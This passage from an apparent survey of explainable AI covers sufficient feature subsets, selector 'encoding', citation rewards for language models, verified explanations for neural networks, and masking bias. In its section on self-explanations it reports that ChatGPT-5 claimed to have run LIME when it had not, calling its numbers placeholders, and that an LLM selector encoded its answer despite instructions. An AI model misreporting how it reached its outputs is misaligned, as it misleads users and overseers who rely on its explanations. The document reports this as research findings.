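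When L2X selected a single pixel from each MNIST image, accuracy was 96% with its own predictor but 11.4% with the evaluator, about the rate of guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93% to 50%. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which first trains the predictor on random masks, like the evaluator, and then trains the selector to choose features that let this predictor predict the label. This prevents the selector from encoding the label in its choice of features. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 94% to 87%, and it picked the deciding feature every time in the synthetic tasks. But it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 11% of its picks compared with at most 3%.

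Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether each selection showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

EVAL-X detects selections whose values are uninformative, but a selector can also pick real evidence for only one side. For example, a selector that knows the lender's decision could always show a single feature that points towards it.

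| Applicant | Feature shown | Evaluator's chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, has a job | Steady job: yes | 68.75% |
| Approved, no job | Savings: yes | 56.25% |
| Rejected, no job | Steady job: no | 12.5% |
| Rejected, has a job and a default | Past default: yes | 25% |
| Rejected, has a job, no default | Savings: no | 25% |

The evaluator's estimate is on the correct side of 50% in every row, so it reproduces all the lender's decisions using one feature for each. Yet the lender rejects five of the sixteen possible kinds of applicant with a steady job.

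This weakness is easy to exploit in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews built from the words most strongly associated with the model's predicted label. The procedure used nothing else from the model, yet the explanations scored above EVAL-X's cutoff for detecting encoding at every length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

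*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both kinds of cheating. An explanation encodes if the selector's choice of features gives information about the answer beyond what the features' values give. In the table's first row, a steady job alone gives a 68.75% chance of approval, but knowing that the selector chose to show the job makes approval certain, so the explanation encodes. An explanation that does not encode contains all the informative features used to make it. Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR, EVAL-X and FRESH (which trains a new classifier on the selected text alone) do not always rank such explanations above encoding ones. They developed a score, STRIPE-X, that does.

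### Sufficient subset training

The 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues proposes a different design, *sufficient subset training*, in which a single network both selects features and makes the prediction. The network outputs the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, both computed from the same hidden layers. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset $S$.

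Training runs the network twice on every example. The first run, on the complete input, produces a prediction and a subset. The second run uses a mixed input, with the real values on $S$ and other values everywhere else. Training then lowers the sum

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The *prediction loss* $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the first run gives to the correct class. The *faithfulness loss* $L_{\text{faith}}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the second run gives to the class predicted in the first, whether or not that prediction was correct. If the first run predicts "approve", the loss is 0.11 when the second run gives approval a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives 0.2. The *cardinality loss* $L_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the numbers in the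 explanation output, which pushes the network to mark fewer features. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance among the three losses. In the image experiments, Bassan and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and tuned only $\xi$.

The features outside $S$ can take baseline values, random values or values chosen by an attack, matching the three definitions of sufficiency. The attack runs during training and changes these features in many small steps, searching within a set distance of their original values for the ones that disrupt the prediction most. Surviving the attack doesn't prove that $S$ is sufficient, because the search can miss a counterexample.

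| Data | Other features in training and test | Features in subset | Prediction held | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Attack, changes up to 0.12 | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack, changes up to 0.12 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | Attack, changes up to 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| MNIST | All zero | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26% |
| MNIST | Uniformly random | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36% |
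| Film reviews | Mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| Film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87% |
| Sentence pairs | Mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |
| Sentence pairs | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61% |

These models explain a prediction in about a ten-thousandth of a second or less for an image and about a thousandth for a text, while the search methods took between a tenth of a second and several minutes. Training them takes at least twice as long as usual, and longer with the attack.

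The gain in quality varies. On sentence pairs, the trained subsets passed at least 95% of the time, while no search method passed more than half the time, but the trained subsets contained at least three times as many words as the sufficient input subsets. On ImageNet, the trained subsets were about three times as large as the sufficient input subsets and preserved the prediction only slightly more often. Anchors preserved it more often than either, but used far more of the image.

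These comparisons involve different networks. The search methods explained ordinary classifiers, whereas sufficient subset training explains a classifier trained on mixed inputs. Sufficient subset training cannot explain a model already in use, and the classifier it trains is noticeably less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary one.

Some of the subset sizes are also questionable. With a threshold of 0.5, a network whose explanation output has barely moved from its random starting point marks about half of the features. Bassan and colleagues saw this on MNIST when they set $\xi$ close to zero. The subsets for random words are about that size, at 50% and 54% of the text, so they may reflect the starting point as much as any learned choice.

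In the random-fill experiment, the smallest subsets covered 0.65% of an MNIST image, or about five pixels. Five pixels surrounded by random grey values are weak evidence for any digit, yet they preserved 99% of the predictions. The network may have learned to encode its prediction in its choice of pixels, since the same training adjusts both that choice and how the network interprets the pixels, and nothing in the loss prevents such a code. In the attack experiment, changes of at most 0.12 leave most of the digit visible, so the predictions might survive whichever pixels are selected. Measuring what the eleven or so selected pixels contribute would require comparing them with eleven random ones.

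The method also works for sequences. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* applies it to next-step prediction on four event logs from banking and IT support. The extra output did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it.

### Which parts of a prompt were enough

Few people can retrain a large language model, so explanations of its answers usually depend on deleting parts of the prompt. The basic method is LIME, an attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It deletes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per word.

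LIME fails on long documents. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding which state's law governs a 6,000-word contract. With 1,000 trial deletions, LIME has to estimate 6,000 weights, one per word, from 1,000 observations. Most trials also delete part of the relevant clause. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, a ten-word clause stays intact in about one trial in a thousand.

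Focus-LIME first uses a small model to narrow the document. It scores the paragraphs by deletion, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into sentences, scores those, and continues until only a short stretch of text remains. Then it runs LIME on the large model, deleting words within that stretch and leaving the rest of the document in place. Liu and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions about contracts. Deleting the ten highest-ranked words lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by 0.22 on average, and deleting the top hundred lowered it by 0.75. Deleting the words that ordinary LIME ranked highest made no measurable difference. When Focus-LIME listed twice as many words as expert lawyers had marked as evidence, its list included 91% of the lawyers' words.

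The test shows that the listed words were needed, but not that they would have been enough without the rest of the contract. The small model can also exclude a passage by itself, because the large model never tests passages that the small one has discarded.

A yes-or-no answer is effectively a class, so it is clear what counts as the same prediction. A paragraph of text is different. After almost any deletion, a language model will word its answer a little differently, and demanding identical text would make nearly every part of the prompt necessary. The usual solution is to fix the response $r$ that the model originally gave and measure how probable it remains. A language model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product:

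$$p(r \mid C) = \prod_t p(r_t \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where $C$ is the context, such as a set of documents, and $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this quantity in the same way that LIME uses a class probability. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a weighted sum in which most sentences get a weight of zero. With sentences instead of words as features, far fewer trials are enough.

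The measure has two weaknesses. First, it tracks wording, so a deletion that leads the model to state the same fact in other words counts as a change. Second, each token's probability depends on both the context and the earlier part of the response. If a response names Illinois in its first sentence, the word remains easy to predict in the third, even after the contract's clause about Illinois has been deleted. Explaining a long response one statement at a time therefore makes sense, since each statement may have its own sources.

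SelfCite (2025), by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, turns the same deletions into a training signal. The language model writes a statement $r$ and cites a set of sentences $E$ from the context. The reward has one part for necessity, which is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the cited sentences are missing, and one for sufficiency, which is how well it holds up when only those sentences remain:

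$$\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big].$$

The terms for the full context cancel, which leaves $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$. The system samples several candidate citations, ranks them by this reward, and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, so people do not have to label citations.

The two halves can conflict. Suppose two sentences in a contract each name the governing law. The statement has a probability of 0.8 if the model's context includes at least one of them, and 0.01 otherwise. Either sentence alone is a minimal sufficient subset. But citing one gives a reward of 0, because the other still supports the statement, while citing both gives $\log(0.8/0.01)$, or about 4.4. The reward therefore favours complete citations over minimal ones.

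### Language models' own lists of important words

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt, but asking can change the decision being explained. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose between options for affordable housing. Asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices.

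In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such lists on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B for a decision on each pair of records in ten datasets and an importance score for every field or word. They then deleted the highest-scoring features, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and plotted the accuracy of decisions based on the remaining features. The area under that curve is small if the top features were the important ones.

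The area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for the models' own scores. Two methods that compute scores by altering the records and rerunning the model did better, with areas below 0.1. The test favors those methods because it resembles the way they work, and deleting parts of a record can produce unrealistic inputs. But the self-reported scores also did poorly on other checks. When Teofili and colleagues reworded the request, Claude and Llama each gave rankings of fields that often agreed only weakly across wordings, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. A model's ranking of fields often had almost no correlation with its ranking of the words in those fields.

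The models also proposed small record edits intended to reverse the decision. At the level of whole fields, 63% to 81% of these edits worked, compared with 82% to 100% of edits found by search.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had produced its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, and in several answers it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb, in which fields that differ between the records count towards a high score, and said it had not run the full algorithm. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

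Language models can encode as well. Puli and colleagues prompted one to select the words that determine a film review's sentiment, with instructions designed to prevent encoding, but STRIPE-X still detected encoding. One would expect this from a system that reads the whole review, classifies its sentiment and then looks for words that fit.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. The paper argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can write rationales, and that crediting the model with explaining its decision requires separate evidence.

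A self-reported list can still be useful as a first guess. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, prompts the model for the important features in three different ways, keeps the ones named most often, and uses a deletion-based method to test only those. If the shortlisted features have little effect, it adds more. Its scores were nearly as good as those from a full search, and it used a tenth to a hundredth of the tokens.

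## Proving that a subset is sufficient

Tests on masked or random inputs can support a claim that a subset is sufficient, but an untested input may still change the prediction. A proof has to rule out every such input. This takes far more computation than testing, and subsets proven sufficient usually contain more features than those that only pass tests.

### The remove-and-verify loop

Most methods build a provably sufficient subset by removal. They start with every feature fixed at its actual value, which is trivially sufficient, and take the features one at a time:

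1. Free the feature, so that it can take any allowed value, along with all the features that are already free.
2. Run a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no combination of those values changes the prediction.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again, permanently.

The features still fixed at the end form the subset. If a feature could not be freed when it was tested, it still cannot be freed once more features are free, so the final subset is minimal.

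Verification for the lender takes only simple arithmetic, because the worst case removes every free helpful feature and keeps the past default. The loop runs as follows in the order A to E, with a threshold of 4 points.

| Feature tried | Worst-case score if free | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (job) | 3 | Stays fixed |
| B (savings) | 4 | Free |
| C (guarantor) | 2 | Stays fixed |
| D (residence) | 3 | Stays fixed |
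| E (default) | 4 | Free |

The loop returns ACD. In the reverse order, it frees the default and the long residence and returns ABC. Both subsets have three features, but the order can also change a subset's size. If the lender lowered its threshold to 3 points, going from A to E would free the job first and end with BCD, while the reverse order would end with AB.

Verifying a neural network is much harder. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so every unit switches between two linear formulas, and an exact verifier may have to work through a huge number of on-off combinations. A faster kind of verifier pushes guaranteed bounds through the network layer by layer. Any proof it finds is valid, but its bounds may be too wide to prove a true claim. Suppose one path through a network contributes $x$ to the output and another contributes $-x$, with $x$ between 0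 and 1. The total is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic adds $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$ and gets $[-1, 1]$. When a verifier's result is inconclusive, the loop keeps the feature fixed. The resulting subset is still sufficient, but it may no longer be minimal.

### Why linear models are easy

For a model that adds up weighted features, one can find a minimum subset without a loop. With no features fixed, the worst-case score for the lender's applicant is −2. Fixing the job raises this score by 3, fixing savings or the guarantor raises it by 2 each, fixing long residence raises it by 1, and fixing the default leaves it unchanged.

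We then fix features one at a time, starting with the largest gain, until the worst case passes. The worst-case score rises from −2 to 1, then 3, then 5, so ABC is sufficient. No pair is sufficient, because fixing the two features with the largest gains raises the score only to 3. The same argument works for any linear model, because replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger gain always raises the worst-case score.

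### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work can grow with the size of the input. *Polynomial* problems are tractable. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and in *coNP* if it can do so for a "no". Deciding whether a subset is provably sufficient for a neural network is a coNP problem, because one counterexample proves the answer is "no".

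Finding a minimum subset involves asking whether *some* subset of at most $k$ features preserves the prediction for *every* completion, meaning every way to fill in the other features. Even after guessing the right subset, checking it is a coNP problem. Questions of this "some, then every" form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$. The class *#P* contains counting problems, such as how many completions the lender would approve. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial algorithm exists for the complete problems of any of these classes except the polynomial one.

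In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how computationally hard it is to prove that a subset is sufficient for three kinds of model when all features are yes-or-no.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check that a subset is provably sufficient | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
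| Decide whether one with at most $k$ features exists | Polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count the completions that get a "yes" | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

Under masking, the second task is only NP-complete for a network, because running the model once is enough to check a guessed subset. Most methods settle for a minimal subset because the loop that finds one needs one verifier call per feature, whereas finding a minimum subset can require exponentially many.

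Random draws make the problem even harder. Checking whether a subset is δ-sufficient requires counting what share of the completions preserve the prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a minimum δ-sufficient subset for a neural network is hard for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$. Problems in this class can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine that can tell whether most of a huge set of cases pass.

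Although counting is easy for decision trees, Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding even a minimal δ-sufficient subset for a tree is NP-hard when δ is below 1. The loop finds a minimal provably sufficient subset for a tree in polynomial time, but it fails for δ-sufficiency because fixing another feature can lower the probability, as when the default turns AB into ABE.

Most of this difficulty again disappears for linear models. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) proved that if every free feature is set by a fair coin flip, no set of $k$ features preserves the prediction with higher probability than the $k$ features that support it most. For the lender's applicant, the best sets of one, two and three features are A, AB and ABC, which preserve the prediction with probabilities of 68.75%, 87.5% and 100%. The exact probabilities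 are #P-hard to compute for a large model, but one can estimate them by sampling.

An estimate leads to the wrong subset only if the true probability is very close to δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore draw the threshold at random from a narrow range around δ, which makes a near-tie unlikely, and then use binary search to find the smallest $k$ that passes. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, but grows as the range narrows or the accepted risk of error shrinks. A bank customer who asks for 95% may get a minimum subset for 94.9997% instead.

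The problem also becomes easier when one subset has to explain all of a model's decisions. For a *global* δ-sufficient subset, we fix the subset's features at each applicant's own values, find the probability that the decision stays the same, and average that probability over all applicants. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues showed that adding a feature never lowers this average. For the lender, adding the default to AB lowers this applicant's probability from 87.5% to 75% but raises the average over all possible applicants from 72.7% to 79.7%.

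Removing features one at a time therefore produces a minimal global subset in polynomial time. This works for decision trees, and for any model if the draws come from a fixed dataset. The same task for a single decision is NP-hard. But a global subset identifies the features that matter across the lender's decisions, which doesn't explain why the lender approved this applicant.

### The price of certainty

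A subset that provably guarantees a prediction can be much larger than one that preserves it with high probability. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one worth 1,000 points and the others worth 1 point each, that gives a positive prediction when the features present total at least 1,250 points. For an input with every feature present, a provably sufficient subset must contain the large feature and at least 250 of the small ones. But if each small feature is independently present with probability one half, about 500 of them will be present, and fixing the large feature alone preserves the prediction with a probability above 99.9999%.

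That figure depends on how often each small feature is present. If each were present only a fifth of the time, about 200 would be present on average, and fixing only the large feature would almost never be enough to reach the threshold. The proof would still hold, because it assumes nothing about how common each value is.

The difference was smaller but still clear on census data. Wang and colleagues explained a tree-based classifier with 11 features from the Adult dataset. The smallest provably sufficient subsets had 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough for an average probability of 95%.

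### Proofs for image classifiers

*VERIX* (Wu, 2022) presents a system that produces proved explanations for image classifiers. For a handwritten 2, the subset contains white pixels along the digit's outline and some black background pixels. The background pixels are included because brightening them might turn the 2 into another digit.

The original system processes pixels one by one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a faster version, VeriX+, with three main changes:

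- **Order.** It lets each pixel vary alone within the allowed range and computes how low the score of the predicted class could fall. It then tries to free the pixels with the smallest effect first.
- **Batches.** It tries to free half of the pixels in one check. If the check fails, it splits that half and tries again. This gives the same subset as the one-by-one loop, usually with far fewer checks, though it takes more if nearly every pixel has to stay.
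- **Rivals.** To prove that a 2 stays a 2, the verifier has to rule out nine other digits. VeriX+ starts with the digit that the network considers next most likely, so a check that is going to fail tends to fail early.

The table gives average results for small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Free pixels could change by 5% of the brightness range on MNIST and 1% on the others.

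| Images and network | Pixels in image | VeriX subset | VeriX seconds | VeriX+ subset | VeriX+ seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
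| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The better order accounts for the entire reduction in size. Wu and colleagues also tried QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm that can find smaller subsets by changing the order as it runs. It removed up to 63 pixels on average with the original order, but less than one with the new order.

These networks are tiny. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten units each. Even so, the subsets proved sufficient for CIFAR-10 cover about half of the image.

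Testing all the pixels separately, in parallel, and freeing every pixel that passes is unsound, though it would be faster. On the lender's full application, for example, savings and the guarantor would each pass alone, but freeing both allows a rejection.

*FAME*, published in March 2026, frees pixels in batches. It computes a linear formula that never understates how far a rival class could catch up with the predicted one. The formula gives the most that changing each pixel could help the rival, and a batch is safe to free if these amounts add up to no more than the predicted class's lead. The lender's applicant is 2 points above the bar, and freeing A to E could lower the score by up to 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 points respectively. D and E are therefore safe to free together, since they total 1 point, but B and C are not, since they total 4.

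Finding the largest safe batch is NP-hard when there are many rival classes, so FAME chooses pixels greedily. The linear formula is also looser when many pixels can vary, so FAME limits how many can change at once, frees a batch, recomputes the formula and repeats.

FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per image on four of the MNIST and traffic-sign networks from the VeriX+ experiments, while VeriX+ took 14 to 185 seconds on the same computer. FAME's subsets were smaller on three of the networks and slightly larger on the fourth. Its subsets are minimal only relative to the approximate formula, so a final pass with an exact verifier can shrink them further. For the convolutional MNIST network, this pass reduced the average from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the time from 6 seconds to 34.

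Explanation sizes are hard to compare across papers. In the FAME experiments, VeriX+ explanations averaged 280 pixels for the fully connected MNIST network, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 180 for the same network and the same allowed changes.

FAME also produced proofs for ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers. Exact verification ran out of time or memory on this network. Each pixel could change by at most 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range. A single round freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 but took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

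The reported average for the complete procedure is 241 freed pixels. This is the lower of the two averages, even though the procedure's additional steps can only free more pixels, so the averages presumably cover different sets of images. By either average, the certified subset still contains more than half of the picture, and by the lower one it contains about three quarters.

### Networks made of separate parts

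Instead of building a better verifier, one can build a network that is easier to verify. A *neural additive model* gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ can be any curve, but no feature affects another's contribution. The reasoning for linear models therefore still applies once we know how far each curve can fall within the allowed range.

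*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to bound the lowest point of each feature's curve, narrowing the bounds only until the features can be ranked by possible loss. A binary search then finds how many features must stay fixed, starting with the one with the largest possible loss. The resulting subset is provably the smallest sufficient one, which is infeasible to find for ordinary networks of the same size. The table compares this method with the remove-and-verify loop, run once in an arbitrary order and once with the least sensitive features first.

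| Data | Minimum subset | Loop, arbitrary order | Loop, least sensitive first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On breast cancer data, a minimal subset was about four times as large as a minimum one. The new method was slower only on HELOC.

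People usually interpret additive models by plotting each curve from sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether sampling was good enough by replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations took 5 to 7 seconds to compute and contained about three features, but only 31% of them passed verification on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC, because a curve can dip between two sampled points.

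Additive models can lose accuracy because they leave out interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, published in November 2026, adds small networks that each take a few features as input. Finding a minimum subset then becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-hard again, even when each network takes at most a fixed number of features. The problem is hard because a free feature may appear in several parts of the model, and the value that is worst for one part may be best for another.

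One of two ways around this is to use a test stricter than sufficiency, which takes the worst value of a shared feature separately for each part of the model. Suppose a free feature appears in two parts. The first contributes −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second contributes 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the prediction holds, but the stricter test adds −2 and −2 to get −4 and rejects the subset. Any subset that passes is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient one may exist. On nine tabular datasets, this method gave the smallest subsets on average for only four, though it was faster than the loop on eight.

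The other way is to restrict the interactions so that the features fall into small groups with no connections between them. Treating each group as a single part then gives a true minimum. The resulting subsets were the smallest on all nine datasets. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of the loop. Finding the minimum gets harder as the groups grow. On a bike-sharing dataset, allowing interactions among four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the method no longer finished on every input.

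### How far the free features may move

All of the proofs for images restrict the free pixels to a small range around their actual values. With a limit of 5%, a black pixel can become a very dark grey, and an unselected pixel in the stroke of a 2 remains nearly white. The proof for the convolutional MNIST network therefore shows that 101 pixels are enough when the other 683 stay close to their actual values, not when those 683 are removed. The main experiments on additive models with interactions also keep the free features within 0.1 of their actual values. Only a proof over the full range of the free features makes the subset a rule for every input that shares its values.

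A wider range can never make the minimum subset smaller, because a proof for the wide range also covers the narrow one. If the range is narrow enough, even the empty subset is sufficient. Wu and colleagues leave images where this happens out of their averages. These images made up 4% of the correctly classified digits for an ordinary MNIST network, but 52% for a network trained to resist attacks. For the remaining digits, that training reduced the average subset from 177 pixels to 128.

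The size of these subsets therefore partly measures how fragile a prediction is. Misclassified digits needed 399 pixels on average, more than twice as many as correctly classified ones. A simple classifier given only the subset size and the network's confidence could separate correct predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

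### When features constrain each other

A proof over all combinations of values also covers combinations that cannot occur. Suppose the lender accepts guarantors only for applicants who have savings. The original proof still covers applications with a guarantor and no savings, although none can exist. If we exclude that case, a job and a guarantor are sufficient, because the guarantor implies savings and the worst-case score is $3+2+2-2=5$. The minimal provably sufficient subsets become AC and ABD.

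Cooper and Amgoud (2024) showed in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that when impossible inputs are excluded, each original minimal sufficient subset contains a new one, which may be smaller. But they also found that excluding these inputs can create explanations unrelated to how the model works.

Suppose a clinic's model clears patients for an X-ray whenever they are not pregnant, and uses no other information. For a male patient, "not pregnant" is a minimal sufficient subset. Since men cannot be pregnant, "male" is another, even though the model does not use the patient's sex. Cooper and Amgoud call an explanation like this *superfluous*. The proof that "male" is sufficient is correct, but the link between "male" and the decision comes from the constraint rather than the model.

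The number of superfluous explanations can be very large. Suppose a model uses only one of 21 features, and this feature is present exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If all 21 are present, any 10 of the other 20 form a minimal sufficient subset. This gives 184,756 superfluous explanations, in addition to the one consisting of the feature the model uses.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the possible inputs that each explanation covers. They discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers all the same inputs and more. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, while "male" covers only men, so they discard "male." The same rule leaves only the single-feature explanation in the example with 21 features. However, the rule can't separate two features that always agree, because they cover the same inputs. Both remain as explanations even if the model uses only one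 of them.

Constraints also increase the computation needed for the proofs. Checking explanations only against a sample of possible inputs, such as a dataset, greatly reduces the worst-case complexity, but the guarantee then covers only that sample. A new applicant could match one explanation for approval and another for rejection.

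## Whether a sufficient subset is the model's reason

The lender's formula gives a sensible score to any combination of features, including combinations that no applicant has. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, which may include nothing like a photograph that is 95% black or a review that is mostly mask tokens. Masking methods test sufficiency on such inputs, so a passed test may reveal little about how the network treated the full input.

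### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking can make an input *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. A common complaint is that when the model's confidence drops, one can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this complaint is too weak. For a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the output to change. A model trained on data that resembled masked inputs would be a different model.

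Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that "not" and "bad" were important expects to learn how the model has come to treat those words as evidence, which should depend on the training data. But the model's output on masked inputs also depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from.

Hase and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains a rating by masking the word. Every masked input is the same lone mask token, which never occurred in this training. The explanation compares the word's rating with BERT's output for that token, but the training data did not determine that output. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation *socially misaligned* because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

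To test how much the method of removing words matters, they trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on film-review sentences and on pairs of sentences. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five methods. The two best methods were inserting mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed words. For BERT on film reviews, setting the words' internal representations to zero was up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than using mask tokens. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it sounds more natural than masking.

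Their remedy is *counterfactual training*. Each training batch also includes a masked copy of every text, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words kept. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between ways of removing words.

It also changed which explanations looked sufficient. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's confidence in its original prediction fell when it was given only the selected words of a sentence pair. Each figure is an average over selections of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A negative figure means BERT was more confident with the selection than with the whole pair.

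| Method of selection | Ordinary BERT | BERT with counterfactual training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Best of many random selections | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

With a budget of about 1,000 model runs, random guessing found selections that fully preserved the ordinary model's confidence. After counterfactual training, neither random guessing nor a more careful search found any. Hase and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is easier to achieve when masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because some fragments then raise its confidence close to 100%. On the other datasets, however, the sufficiency scores from random guessing changed little after counterfactual training.

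Like sufficient subset training, counterfactual training can't explain a model that is already in use.

### Bias from the mask

A mask can also push predictions in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed square patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two networks. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but omitted them for ViT-S, a vision transformer, because a transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some missing.

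As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With random patches missing, a photograph of a flatworm resembled a crossword puzzle, and ResNet-50 classified it as one. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, most of its predictions had little relation to the original class. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

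Jain and colleagues then tested how this affects LIME, which scores image regions by masking them. They ran it with eight different mask colours and compared the lists of highest-scoring regions. For ResNet-50, the lists from two colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. Masking LIME's highest-ranked regions also changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than masking random regions. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out made LIME's regions clearly better than random ones.

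Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the problem in a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, when they masked patches instead of leaving them out. The model correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but it answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

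$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

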